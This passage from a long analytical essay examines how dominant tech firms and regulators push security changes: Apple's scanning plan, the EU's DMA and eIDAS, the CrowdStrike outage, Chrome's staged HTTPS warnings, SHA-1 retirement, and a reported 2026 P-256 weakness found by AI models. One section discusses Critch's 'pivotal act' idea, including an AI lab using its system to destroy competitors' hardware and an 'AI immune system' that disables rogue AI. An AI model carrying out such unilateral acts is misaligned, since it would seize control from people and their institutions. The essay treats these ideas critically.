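Apple kept a narrower child-safety feature, Communication Safety, first released in December 2021. It warns children when they receive or try to send messages containing nudity. The phone does all the analysis, and Apple doesn't see the images. By 2023 Apple had turned it on by default for all child accounts, extended it to video and offered the technology to other developers. The feature cannot find people who store abuse images, but it shows that a company may still act on a problem after rejecting one design. Someone who wants a change could ask early which version the actor could defend in public.

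### What people could have seen beforehand

| Question | Third-party cookies | Photo scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Publishers and advertising firms, including Google | iPhone users, through lost privacy and possible false accusations |
| Who gains? | Chrome users, who pay nothing for the browser | Abused children, who have little influence over Apple |
| Will rivals follow? | They already blocked the cookies but did not want Google's replacement | Other companies scanned photos on their servers, not on phones |
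| Does it help the actor's business? | It could weaken Google's advertising rivals but also reduce its own ad income | It undercut Apple's reputation for privacy |
| Who can block it? | Competition authorities | Customers and critics, through public pressure |

Most of these answers were available when the companies made their announcements. Apple had even advertised with the line "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone." The size of the publishers' loss was not yet known, nor was the rivals' lack of interest in Topics, which Malwarebytes' *Google admits it can't quite quit third-party cookies* described.

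Complaints alone are a poor warning sign because almost any change of this size attracts them. They deserve more attention when they go to a body with legal power over the actor, or when the actor can't answer them by improving the design. For example, Apple could have reduced false matches, but it couldn't guarantee what governments would ask for in ten years.

### How states limit chokepoint actors

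The EU's Digital Markets Act limits the power of very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The first companies named as gatekeepers, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, have had to comply since March 2024. Apple, for example, must let iPhone users in the EU install apps from other stores, and phone users there must be offered a choice of browsers. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated violations. In April 2025 it issued the first fines, charging Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

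The Act makes it easier to leave these companies, which weakens the hold that makes them chokepoints. A gatekeeper may still take security measures if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified. For instance, Apple still runs a basic security check on iPhone apps from other stores. A safety rule that applies equally to a gatekeeper's own products should be easier to justify than one that exempts them.

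The eIDAS regulation, the EU's law on electronic identity, restricts browser makers more directly. In 2021 the Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise a type of website certificate that also names the site's legal owner. Providers approved by EU governments issue these certificates. Mozilla objected that browsers would have to suspend their root program policies, as Biometric Update's *Mozilla to Europeans updating eIDAS* reported.

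A careless CA, or one that obeys a hostile government, can issue a certificate for a bank's website to someone other than the bank. Whoever holds it can impersonate the bank and read what customers send. Browser makers normally respond by removing the CA from their lists, and Mozilla was concerned that the law would stop them. In October 2023 the law's text was still ambiguous and risked undermining trust in browsers, according to the Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023).

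The EU adopted the revised law in April 2024, and the R Street Institute (2024), an American think tank, noted continuing concern about Articles 45 and 45a. Under the final text, browser makers are free to choose how they secure web traffic, but they may act against an approved certificate only if they have substantiated concerns about its security. They must then notify the authorities, and a national supervisor that disagrees can ask them to restore the certificate. The technical standards for the certificates apply from January 6, 2027, according to the copy of the implementing rules in iGrant.io's *eIDAS* documentation.

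How far this overrules the root programs depends on how browsers implement it. A browser could keep using its own list of CAs for encryption and treat the approved certificate only as a label showing the site owner's name. A bad certificate could then mislabel a site but not expose its traffic. If regulators require approved certificates to work for encryption too, a browser maker will find it much harder to drop a bad CA quickly.

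### The case against relying on one actor

Relying on an actor may be unwise even if it is willing to act and nobody overrules it. Nobody elects browser makers, and publishers got formal safeguards in the cookie plan only after a regulator stepped in. States can also take over a chokepoint for their own purposes. The United States and the EU did this with SWIFT, and Apple feared it would happen with photo scanning. A government has more to gain from controlling a tool that is better at inspecting or refusing things.

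Chokepoint firms can also make mistakes. On July 19, 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty configuration file for software that runs deep inside Windows. The file called for 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, and machines crashed when they tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's checks had failed to detect the mismatch, and the firm released the file to everyone at once. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines but including many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

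Government limits on a chokepoint actor may have contributed here. Microsoft cited a 2009 agreement with the European Commission to give outside security firms the same access to Windows that its own security products have. If that is why Microsoft left the access open, a measure to protect competition also left Windows more exposed to other firms' errors.

Staged release would have helped most. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of those machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases for these files and gave customers more control over timing. But such files often contain defences against new attacks, so customers who receive them last stay unprotected for longer.

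Reversing a decision may not undo the harm it caused. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines had already crashed and could not download the correction, so staff spent days repairing them by hand. Google could have restored third-party cookies quickly, but that wouldn't have brought back a publisher that had already gone out of business.

Public notice worked well in Apple's case because critics stopped the plan before it reached anyone's phone. But notice also gives opponents of a good change time to organise, and Google's opponents had more than four years. Competition between browser makers limits one company's error to its own users, but it also makes a fix harder to spread because users can switch browsers.

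### Critch's argument for many actors

Critch objects to relying on single actors for a different reason. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* defines a pivotal act as one large act by which a single institution moves humanity off a dangerous path, such as an AI lab using its system to destroy competitors' hardware. A pivotal process aims for a similar outcome through separate steps by many companies and states. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Different institutions would design, build and install the parts.

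Critch argues that a lab planning to do this alone would frighten other labs into taking more risks to get there first. It would also have to hire people willing to violate other people's property rights, and they might turn on the lab. A process of many steps is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, but it needs more coordination, and Critch doesn't claim that humanity will manage it.

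Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks only drastic acts would be enough, replied in the comments that the example sounds less frightening because it is vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused.

Critch's objection mostly doesn't apply to a chokepoint decision that is lawful and reversible. When Google adds a warning to Chrome, it changes its own software without breaking into anyone's servers, and users, competitors and regulators can all respond. The decision could be one step in a pivotal process, since a more secure internet is part of Critch's example.

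A lawful decision can still alarm people. Advertising firms saw the cookie plan as a threat to their business and organised against it, which is a mild form of the hostility Critch expects. Suppose a dominant maker of AI chips released an update that let it shut down any customer's chips it judged dangerous. Its contracts might allow this, and it could turn the chips back on. Competitors and foreign governments would still have good reason to fear the company and hurry to build their own chips, so the update's effects would be much closer to those of a pivotal act than a browser warning's are. Several chipmakers following public rules, with courts able to overrule them, would be nearer to what Critch wants, though they would still face Yudkowsky's question about the countries that refuse.

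## Raising a requirement in stages: browsers and HTTPS

In December 2014, Google proposed that browsers mark unencrypted websites as unsafe. It then increased the pressure in several steps, and in October 2026 Chrome began asking all its users for permission before opening such a site. Google carried out this plan, unlike its plan to remove third-party cookies.

Raising the requirement in stages meant fewer interruptions for Chrome's users. A warning penalises a website by interrupting its visitors, who may blame the browser. When 35% of page loads use HTTPS, a full-page warning on the rest interrupts 65 page loads in every 100, compared with two in every 100 when 98% use it. In the example of 100 websites, the penalty needed to move the next site shrank as more sites switched. Meanwhile, the penalty a browser maker can reasonably impose grows, because warnings interrupt fewer page loads.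 So a browser can give only a weak push early on, when sites need a strong one, and something else has to cause much of the early switching.

### From a proposal to a default

The 2014 proposal tied each step to a share of traffic instead of a date. Cloudflare's *HTTPS or bust* (2018) lists the proposal's provisional thresholds. Chrome would mark HTTP pages as dubious once 65% of traffic was secure and as non-secure once 75% was. Above 85%, it would stop marking HTTPS pages, because secure pages would by then be normal.

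Google's first label came before the lowest threshold but covered only some pages. At the end of January 2017, Chrome began showing "Not secure" in the address bar on HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. In October 2017 it extended the label to HTTP pages where the user typed anything and to all HTTP pages in private browsing. Schechter (2017), in *Say “yes” to HTTPS*, justified the labels as a way to tell users when a site was not secure and to give its owner a motive to fix it. Chrome labelled every HTTP page from July 2018.

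In 2022 Chrome added a stronger, opt-in setting called "Always Use Secure Connections". With it on, Chrome tries HTTPS first and, if that fails, shows a full-page warning that the user can click through. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial in Chrome 141 that turned the setting on for a small percentage of users, and announced that Chrome would turn it on for everyone in a year.

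| When | What Chrome did about HTTP pages | HTTPS share of page loads |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Nothing yet; Google made its proposal | 32% in Firefox |
| January 2017 | Labelled pages asking for passwords or card numbers | 52% in Firefox |
| October 2017 | Labelled pages where users type, and all pages in private browsing | 64% in Chrome on Android, over 75% on Macs |
| July 2018 | Labelled all pages | About 75% in Firefox (Cloudflare's forecast) |
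| 2022 | Offered a full-page warning to users who wanted it | 95–99% in Chrome |
| 2025–2026 | Made the warning a default, first for a trial group, then for over 1 billion users of Enhanced Safe Browsing (April 2026), then for everyone (October 2026) | Nearly 97% to over 99% in Chrome, public sites only (2025) |

The two browsers' figures are not directly comparable. Firefox's long-running count was only a little over 80% at the end of 2024. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a study from Firefox's maker Mozilla, explains that the method behind this count underreports HTTPS.

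### Why labels stopped being enough

HTTPS rose from 30–45% of Chrome navigations in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then mostly levelled off. How much the remaining HTTP navigations matter depends on the attacker. Each page that switches to HTTPS reduces what someone recording traffic in bulk can read, so going from 40% to 98% removes most of it. But an attacker who wants to take over one person's browser needs only one HTTP navigation, which they can redirect to a page full of malware. Thompson and colleagues note that attackers have done this to chosen targets, and that the software for it is easy to get.

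The "Not secure" label did little about this. It appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data, and people often overlook it, as DeBlasio and colleagues point out. It also never appears on a redirect. Suppose a user types a shop's address, the browser contacts the shop over HTTP, and the shop immediately redirects it to HTTPS. An attacker can step in during that first contact, yet the user sees only a secure page and has no reason to complain. Many of the remaining HTTP navigations were redirects like this. The sites' owners faced no penalty for them, which probably explains why sites that could have switched easily had not. Thompson and colleagues write that for many of these organisations the change "simply has not received attention".

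Kerschbaumer and colleagues offer another explanation for the flattening they see in Firefox: more people in less developed countries came online. In early 2025, HTTPS carried 98% of page loads in Denmark but only 51% in Sudan. If they are right, some of the remaining HTTP sites belong to owners with less money or technical help, and a warning may hurt those owners without getting them to switch.

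Safari, Firefox, Edge and Chrome already take a milder step by trying HTTPS first, even when a link points to HTTP. But if the attempt fails, a browser without a warning falls back to HTTP, and an attacker on the network can make the attempt fail. A warning gives the user a chance to stop before the browser uses HTTP.

Leaving the warning optional would have protected few people. Only about two million Firefox users have ever turned on HTTPS-Only Mode, Mozilla's version of the setting, and about a third of them turned it off again. For comparison, the Mozilla study used data from more than 140 million Firefox users.

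Blocking HTTP altogether would have been too strict. Kerschbaumer and colleagues argue that it would cut people off from old but valuable websites that nobody maintains, and from the settings pages of their own routers. They suggest that browsers might one day refuse HTTP only for newly created sites. But a browser has no reliable way to tell how old a site is.

### Keeping the warnings rare

For about a decade, Google had published the share of Chrome navigations that used HTTPS. Before deciding whom to warn, it broke down the remaining HTTP navigations. By far the largest source was private addresses, such as 192.168.0.1, which many home routers use for their settings page. Excluding them raised the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. Mozilla found a similar pattern in Firefox in early 2025, when 5.5% of page loads went to local addresses over HTTP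 and 2.4% went to other HTTP sites.

The default warning exempts private addresses such as 192.168.0.1. Millions of routers share that address, so no one owns it and no certificate authority can issue an ordinary certificate for it. A warning would have penalised router owners for something they could not easily fix. The risk is also lower, because an attacker would have to be on the same local network.

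Google also removed a related obstacle. Some manufacturers host a public setup page that sends commands to a device in the customer's home. Browsers stop an HTTPS page from contacting such a device over HTTP, so these manufacturers kept the setup page on HTTP. Chrome now lets an HTTPS page contact the device if the user gives permission, so manufacturers can move the page to HTTPS before the warning starts to drive customers away.

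At each stage Google started where a warning would do the most good or annoy people least. It first labeled pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, since stolen passwords and card numbers do obvious damage. It showed the full-page warning first to people who had chosen Enhanced Safe Browsing, Chrome's stricter protection against dangerous sites. Those people were presumably more willing to put up with interruptions.

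Chrome also remembers the user's answer. According to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*, permission lasts 15 days and each new visit renews it. Someone who reads an HTTP site every morning may therefore see only one warning, while someone who visits once a month sees one each time. This spares users repeated warnings, but it also puts most of the pressure to adopt HTTPS on sites that need new visitors rather than those that rely on regular ones.

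Before the change, Google contacted the companies that accounted for the most HTTP navigations. Persuasion is practical when a few firms cause much of a problem, and the coming warning gave the companies Google contacted a deadline. Companies that manage their employees' browsers can exempt specific sites, and any user can turn the warning off.

In the Chrome 141 trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that after the full launch, nearly 95% of desktop users saw none in a given week and less than 1% saw three or more. Phone users saw warnings even less often. The drop since the trial suggests that some large sites switched to HTTPS during the year of notice, although the two groups of users may have differed.

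Chrome is the first browser to turn this warning on for everyone. Its main rivals still leave it optional, so an annoyed user could switch to one of them, but few people will change browsers over less than one warning a week. Google plans to use a full-page warning again from March 2027, for certificates that depend on the older P-256 keys, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026).

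### What else made sites switch

Browsers were one of several forces pushing sites towards HTTPS. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting unencrypted internet traffic, and public demand for encryption grew. In August 2014 Google's search engine began to rank HTTPS sites slightly higher. The next month Cloudflare gave free encryption to the two million sites on its network.

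Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. It provides certificates for free and lets a program on the site's server do the work the operator used to do. The program requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, such as putting a certain file at a certain address on the site. The program completes the challenge, Let's Encrypt checks the result over the internet, and the program installs the certificate. It repeats the process before each certificate expires.

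Even a free certificate authority (CA) needed browsers to accept its certificates. All major browsers began accepting certificates from Let's Encrypt in October 2015 because IdenTrust, an established CA, vouched for it with its own signature. By January 2017, Let's Encrypt had more than 20 million active certificates.

The Firefox figures that Cloudflare collected give a rough idea of the timing. HTTPS made up about 25% of page loads in late 2013 and 52% when Chrome's first label appeared. Since the same count later passed 80%, about half of the rise came before Chrome labelled a single page. The pace also changed:

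| Period | Rise in Firefox's HTTPS share, points per year |
|---|---|
| From Google's proposal to the launch of Let's Encrypt | 7 |
| From the launch of Let's Encrypt to Chrome's first label | 11 |
| The year after Chrome's first label | 17 |

Growth sped up after free certificates arrived and again after the labels appeared, which fits with both having helped. But new technologies often spread fastest midway through their adoption anyway. Google had announced the first label in September 2016, so some sites may have switched early to avoid it. Cloudflare, which assembled the timeline, sells encryption services and had an interest in making the deadline look urgent.

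*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, credits different causes for leading and smaller sites. Most of the team worked for Google or Mozilla, yet they did not name browser warnings as the main cause. In the year to February 2017, the share of 100 leading sites that used HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44%. The team attributed this to public demand and to new browser features that work only over HTTPS, such as service workers, which let a site function offline. Withholding features is also a browser maker's decision, but it disrupts users less than a warning because they lose nothing they already had. For smaller sites, the team credited Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace. These were informed judgements that the team did not test.

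Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, came closer to separating the causes. They scanned the million most popular sites in August 2017 and found working HTTPS on 60% of the top 10,000 but only 45% of the rest. They then looked for traits that distinguished the sites with HTTPS. A site's age and server software were almost no help, even though Let's Encrypt's automatic tool worked with only some server programs.

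HTTPS adoption varied widely by hosting company. Among the less popular sites, 81% of those on Cloudflare had HTTPS, compared with 24% on GoDaddy and 25% of those that ran their own servers. To find out why, Mirian and colleagues signed up with eight hosting companies as ordinary customers. Cloudflare turned on HTTPS automatically and for free. GoDaddy left it out of its cheapest website builder and charged extra for it on other plans. Cost seemed to matter too, since Let's Encrypt supplied the certificates for 17% of the less popular sites that had them, but only 4% of the top ones. The researchers estimated that HTTPS would reach 69% of the less popular sites if their 20 largest hosting companies moved every customer to it.

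This is still a correlation, because owners who care about security may choose Cloudflare. But Chrome's labels can't easily explain the gap between hosting companies, since they applied to every company's customers. They also can't easily explain the differences between countries. HTTPS use in Chrome on Windows rose by 24 percentage points in Japan in the year to October 2017, compared with 14 in the United States and 16 in Brazil. Schechter linked the Japanese surge to a few large sites, including Rakuten and Yahoo Japan.

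Free certificates and warnings also strengthen each other's effects, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In the example of 100 websites, when switching costs 5, a site will move first only if the penalty for not switching is above 5. If free certificates cut the cost to 1, a penalty of 2 is enough. A mild label that would have achieved nothing in 2006 could therefore work in 2017. Most likely, cheap certificates and hosting companies made mass adoption possible, and the labels then sped it up and prompted owners who had no other reason to act.

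Writing to site owners directly seems to do less. In *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised experiment on sites with badly configured HTTPS, such as those using an outdated version of TLS. They sent some owners a message explaining the problem and how to fix it, which had a limited but statistically significant effect. Messages sent through Google's service for website owners seemed to work better than emails from a university to the site's registered contact, while changes to the wording made no detectable difference. Messages can do more when the danger is severe and well known. Earlier researchers raised the rate of repairs by 47% when they wrote to operators about Heartbleed, a flaw that was in the news at the time.

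### Whether users heed warnings

A full-page warning reduces a site's traffic only if some people turn back. The best field evidence concerns an older kind of warning, which appears when a site's certificate is invalid. Mirian and colleagues summarise the main studies. Akhawe and Felt found that Firefox's warnings stopped far more people from clicking through than Chrome's did. Felt and others then redesigned Chrome's warning, and the new version kept 30% more users from clicking through. A warning's wording and layout can therefore change what people do, although the difference between browsers may partly reflect who uses them.

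These results apply only loosely to the 2026 warning. An invalid certificate can be a sign of an attack, while the new warning means that the site has no secure version, and many users will reasonably continue. The warning can still hurt a site even if most users continue. If 80% click through, a shop with 1,000 first-time visitors loses 200 of them.

The small "Not secure" label probably worked by getting the attention of site owners and their bosses, who are likely to notice it when they open their own site. If visitors tend to overlook the label, it can't have driven many of them away.

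Warnings also become less effective when people see them often. Zeng and colleagues note that browser warnings about sites that are merely misconfigured leave people confused or tired of warnings, so later ones work less well. That is another reason for Google to have waited until HTTP was rare.

### Checking that risk fell too

The share of page loads over HTTPS is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how many people are exposed. Imagine 1,000 users who each load 100 pages a week, with 98% of the pages over HTTPS. That leaves 2,000 insecure loads. If they are spread evenly, an attacker has two chances a week to hijack each user's connection. If 50 users account for all of them, the other 950 are not exposed. The share of users with at least one insecure page load in a week is therefore a better measure of the risk of hijacking.

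Chrome's warning rates come close to this measure, and they suggest that the remaining HTTP is concentrated among few users. But they leave out repeat visits to sites a user has already allowed. They also don't show how many users click "Continue", and those who do are as exposed as before. A fuller check would add the number of people who continue and the number of HTTP visits that follow.

Phishing is a bigger problem for anyone who treats HTTPS as a measure of safety. A phishing site imitates a bank or a shop to get people's passwords. HTTPS protects only against attackers on the network between the user and the site, as Felt and colleagues explain, so it does nothing when the attacker runs the site. A basic certificate proves only that its holder controls a domain name, so a criminal who registers a name that resembles a bank's can get a free certificate for it within minutes.

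Phishing sites also adopted HTTPS, which raised the HTTPS share without making anyone safer. For years, browsers showed a lock icon next to these sites' addresses. Many people took the lock to mean that a site was trustworthy, so wider encryption may even have helped some scams. Cloudflare expected Google to remove the lock in January 2019, but Google did not replace it with a neutral icon on desktop computers until September 2023, after noting that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS.

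HTTPS may displace some password theft rather than prevent it. A thief who can no longer read passwords on a café's Wi-Fi might send phishing emails instead. Measuring this would require counting thefts by method. Suppose that before the switch to HTTPS, thieves stole 100 passwords by interception and 400 by phishing. If interception then fell to 10 and phishing stayed at 400, the switch prevented 90 thefts. But if phishing rose to 490, the thieves changed methods and the total stayed the same.

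Phishing also grows for reasons unrelated to encryption, so a comparison over time is not enough. A better test would compare places that switched to HTTPS at different speeds. If phishing rose no faster in Japan than in Brazil after HTTPS use surged in Japan in 2017, displacement was probably small. Banks and email providers would be good sources of data, because they often investigate how a thief got into an account.

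## Withdrawing weak cryptography: SHA-1 and P-256

A website can't protect itself from a weak signature method just by giving it up. As long as browsers accept certificates signed that way, an attacker who can break the method can forge a certificate for any site. Users are safe only once their browser rejects the method, and the browser then shows an error for every site that still uses it. Adopting HTTPS was different, because each site that switched protected its own visitors.

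Browser makers rejected SHA-1 about twelve years after cryptographers showed that it was weak. AI companies may have found a weakness in P-256 in 2026, and Google has given the web 102 days to stop using it.

### How SHA-1 lasted until 2017

A certificate authority (CA) runs a certificate's contents through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, and signs only that string. The browser hashes the contents again and checks that the signature fits the result. SHA-1, a hash function that the US standards body NIST published in 1995, produces a 160-bit string.

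The method is safe only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two files with the same hash. An attacker who could find collisions might prepare two certificates with the same hash, one for their own site and one for a bank. The CA would sign the first, and the attacker would copy the signature onto the second.

Finding a SHA-1 collision by trial and error should take about 2⁸⁰ calculations. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2⁶⁹, roughly 2,000 times fewer. That was still too many for anyone to try. In December 2008 a group of researchers demonstrated the danger of collisions in an older hash function, MD5. They calculated MD5 collisions on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles and used them to make themselves a CA certificate that browsers trusted.

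NIST told US agencies in 2006 to stop signing with SHA-1 by the end of 2010, and later extended the deadline to the end of 2013. Commercial certificate authorities mostly kept signing with it. In early 2014 Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, found SHA-1 in more than 90% of certificates, including the one on NIST's own website.

Microsoft set the first deadline that CAs couldn't ignore. In November 2013 it announced that they must stop issuing SHA-1 certificates by January 2016 and that Windows would reject the remaining ones a year later. In late 2014, Google's Chrome put a warning symbol on the padlock of sites whose SHA-1 certificates ran into 2017, then began treating those sites as insecure. Owners who had bought the longest-lasting certificates therefore had to act first.

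As the 2016 date approached, several companies asked for exceptions. Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, proposed in October 2015 to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for another year. It withdrew the proposal after three cryptographers estimated that a collision would cost only $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing. Facebook and Cloudflare then suggested a class of SHA-1 certificates that sites would show only to old browsers. Cloudflare estimated that 37 million people would otherwise lose access to encrypted sites, many of them in poorer countries. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers vote on common rules, didn't adopt the proposal.

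Worldpay, which processes card payments, did get an exception. It had about 10,000 terminals that accepted only SHA-1 and relied on the same CAs as browsers. In February 2016 Mozilla allowed Symantec to issue a few more SHA-1 certificates for them. When other payment firms asked for exceptions later that year, they had to publish the exact contents of each certificate beforehand, so that cryptographers could check for signs of a planned collision.

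Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in late January 2017. On February 23, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. The calculation took the equivalent of 6,500 years on one ordinary processor plus 110 years on one graphics processor.

This still wasn't enough to forge a certificate for a bank, because the two files had to begin in the same way. Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin removed that limit in January 2020, using 900 graphics processors for two months. Browsers had finished withdrawing SHA-1 about three years earlier. But attacks on SHA-1 happened to improve gradually and mostly in public, and a twelve-year withdrawal would do little against a sudden discovery.

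Two practical problems had slowed the withdrawal. Until April 2015, CAs could issue certificates valid for five years, so browser makers had to wait for old ones to expire or force owners to replace them early. Some old devices, such as Windows XP machines without the last major update, also couldn't verify signatures made with SHA-256, the replacement.

### How certificate lifetimes shrank

Browser makers have since dealt with the first of these problems. With the CAs' agreement, they cut the maximum certificate lifetime to 39 months in 2015 and 825 days in 2018. In 2019 Google proposed 398 days, or about 13 months. Under the Forum's rules, a change needs the support of two-thirds of the CAs that vote and a majority of the browser makers. All seven browser-side members voted in favour, but the CAs rejected it by 20 votes to 11. Many of their customers still installed certificates by hand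 and would have had to do so twice as often.

Apple then imposed the limit alone. In February 2020 it announced that its devices would reject any certificate issued on or after September 1 that was valid for more than 398 days. Apple didn't need the Forum's permission to change its own root program, and no CA could sell a two-year certificate that failed on every iPhone. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit.

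By April 2025 the CAs had stopped resisting shorter certificate lifetimes. When Apple proposed reducing the maximum in stages to 47 days, 25 CAs voted for it, five abstained and none opposed it. Automatic renewal had spread, which made short lifetimes easier to manage. The CAs had probably also learned that a browser maker could go ahead without them.

Short certificate lifetimes speed up later changes because a CA chooses the key it signs with. When the CA switches to a stronger key, each customer gets the benefit at the next renewal without having to know about it. Suppose CAs stop signing with a weak key 102 days before browsers reject it, which is the notice Google has given for P-256. If every certificate lasts the maximum *L* days and CAs issue them at a steady rate, the share of certificates valid when CAs stopped using the weak key that are still unexpired at the deadline is 1 − 102/*L*,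 or zero when *L* is below 102.

| Limit in force from | Longest lifetime | Old certificates still valid after 102 days |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | 39 months | 91% |
| March 2018 | 825 days | 88% |
| September 2020 | 398 days | 74% |
| March 2026 | 200 days | 49% |
| March 2027 | 100 days | None |
| March 2029 | 47 days | None |

Under the 2015 limit, owners would have had to replace nine out of ten affected certificates early or lose visitors. Most certificates already last only 90 days, which is shorter than the current limit.

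Shorter certificate lifetimes make websites more dependent on CAs and on software that renews certificates reliably. A 47-day certificate has to be renewed almost eight times a year, which few people would want to do by hand. If a CA couldn't issue certificates for seven weeks, all its customers' certificates would expire.

### The weaknesses that AI companies reported

Whereas SHA-1 hashes certificates, P-256 is used to sign them. After hashing a certificate, the CA signs the hash with its private key, and browsers check the signature with the matching public key. P-256 is an elliptic curve that can define the mathematical link between the two keys. The public key is easy to calculate from the private one, but calculating the private key from the public one should take about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any computer can perform. An attacker who found a CA's private key this way could issue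 a certificate for any site on the web.

AI companies had been testing cryptography for months before anyone mentioned P-256. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so it didn't need replacing, but Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw in cryptography already in use.

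According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), The Information reported on November 30 that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), but the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move to post-quantum cryptography at once.

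In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so programmers can't remove them by fixing a bug. The companies did not name an algorithm or publish their methods, but they brought forward their own systems' move to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. They said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Two days earlier, after assessing research that Anthropic had reported, NIST (2026) had also expressed confidence in those standards and called on organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans.

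The link to P-256 is an inference that Valsorda (2026) explains in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. He maintains the cryptography libraries of the programming language Go. The NSA had told operators to look for certain older methods, including every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, which use larger numbers. The list did not include RSA, an older kind of key based on a different mathematical problem. Valsorda thought this pointed to curves of about 256 bits. The NSA had also accepted a combination of old and new key exchange that it used to advise against, and he took this as a sign of haste.

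The move away from P-256 could have a more ordinary explanation than a break. The cryptographer Adam Back noted that the NSA's approved list has left out P-256 since 2015 (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*). Garrett points out in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving an algorithm out doesn't by itself mean that it is insecure. Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* that some former government experts thought the agencies were preparing for an uncertain future rather than reacting to a serious break.

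The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken. He said he didn't know the details, and that cryptographers call a system broken when it is weaker than it was designed to be, even if nobody can exploit the weakness in practice.

Mozilla cryptographers Dennis Jackson and John Schanck assume that someone has made a large advance in attacking at least one widely used cryptographic system with ordinary rather than quantum computers. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) quotes them as saying this could be an "immediate but narrow threat", meaning that well-funded states might use it against valuable targets. But Mozilla told Reuters that it had no inside information, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). Google gave no reason for singling out P-256 and may only have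 been following the NSA's list.

A real weakness in P-256 seems likely on this evidence, but its severity is unknown. Site owners also have much less evidence than they did with SHA-1, when researchers published each attack. They have to trust a handful of companies and agencies that know more than they disclose. For the web this is tolerable, because a false alarm would do little harm. Signatures would be slightly larger and slower to check, and CA staff would have worked through their holidays unnecessarily.

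### Chrome's March 2027 deadline

A website's certificate usually sits at the end of a chain. A root certificate, which the browser already trusts, signs an intermediate certificate, and the certificate authority (CA) uses the intermediate to sign certificates for websites. On December 3, 2026, Google announced that it intends to make Chrome reject any chain in which a root or intermediate uses a P-256 key, starting March 15, 2027. Visitors to an affected site would see a full-page warning. The rule does not cover the site's own key for now, and it exempts private CAs that an organisation has added to its own computers.

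In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) counted who would have to act. He found that 340 of the CA certificates Chrome trusts for websites used P-256 keys. They belong to eight of the 43 CA owners in Chrome's program. Using public logs of issued certificates, he calculated that about 23% of unexpired certificates depend on those 340. Google's own figure is about 25%.

| CA owner | Intermediate certificates with P-256 keys | Share of all unexpired web certificates |
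|---|---|---|
| Google Trust Services | 9 | 15.2% |
| Sectigo | 248 | 5.8% |
| SSL.com | 4 | 2.0% |
| Five others combined | 76 | Under 0.1% |

The number of affected CA certificates is a poor guide to how much work each CA has to do. Sectigo has most of these certificates, but a single intermediate at Google Trust Services, Google's own CA, issued 65% of the affected website certificates. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA on the web, has nothing to replace because its elliptic-curve intermediates already use P-384.

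Hurst, who founded Google Trust Services, defends its original choice of P-256. Experts expected a quantum computer to break P-256 and P-384 at about the same time, so the larger P-384 curve seemed to offer no extra protection, and P-256 made connections faster.

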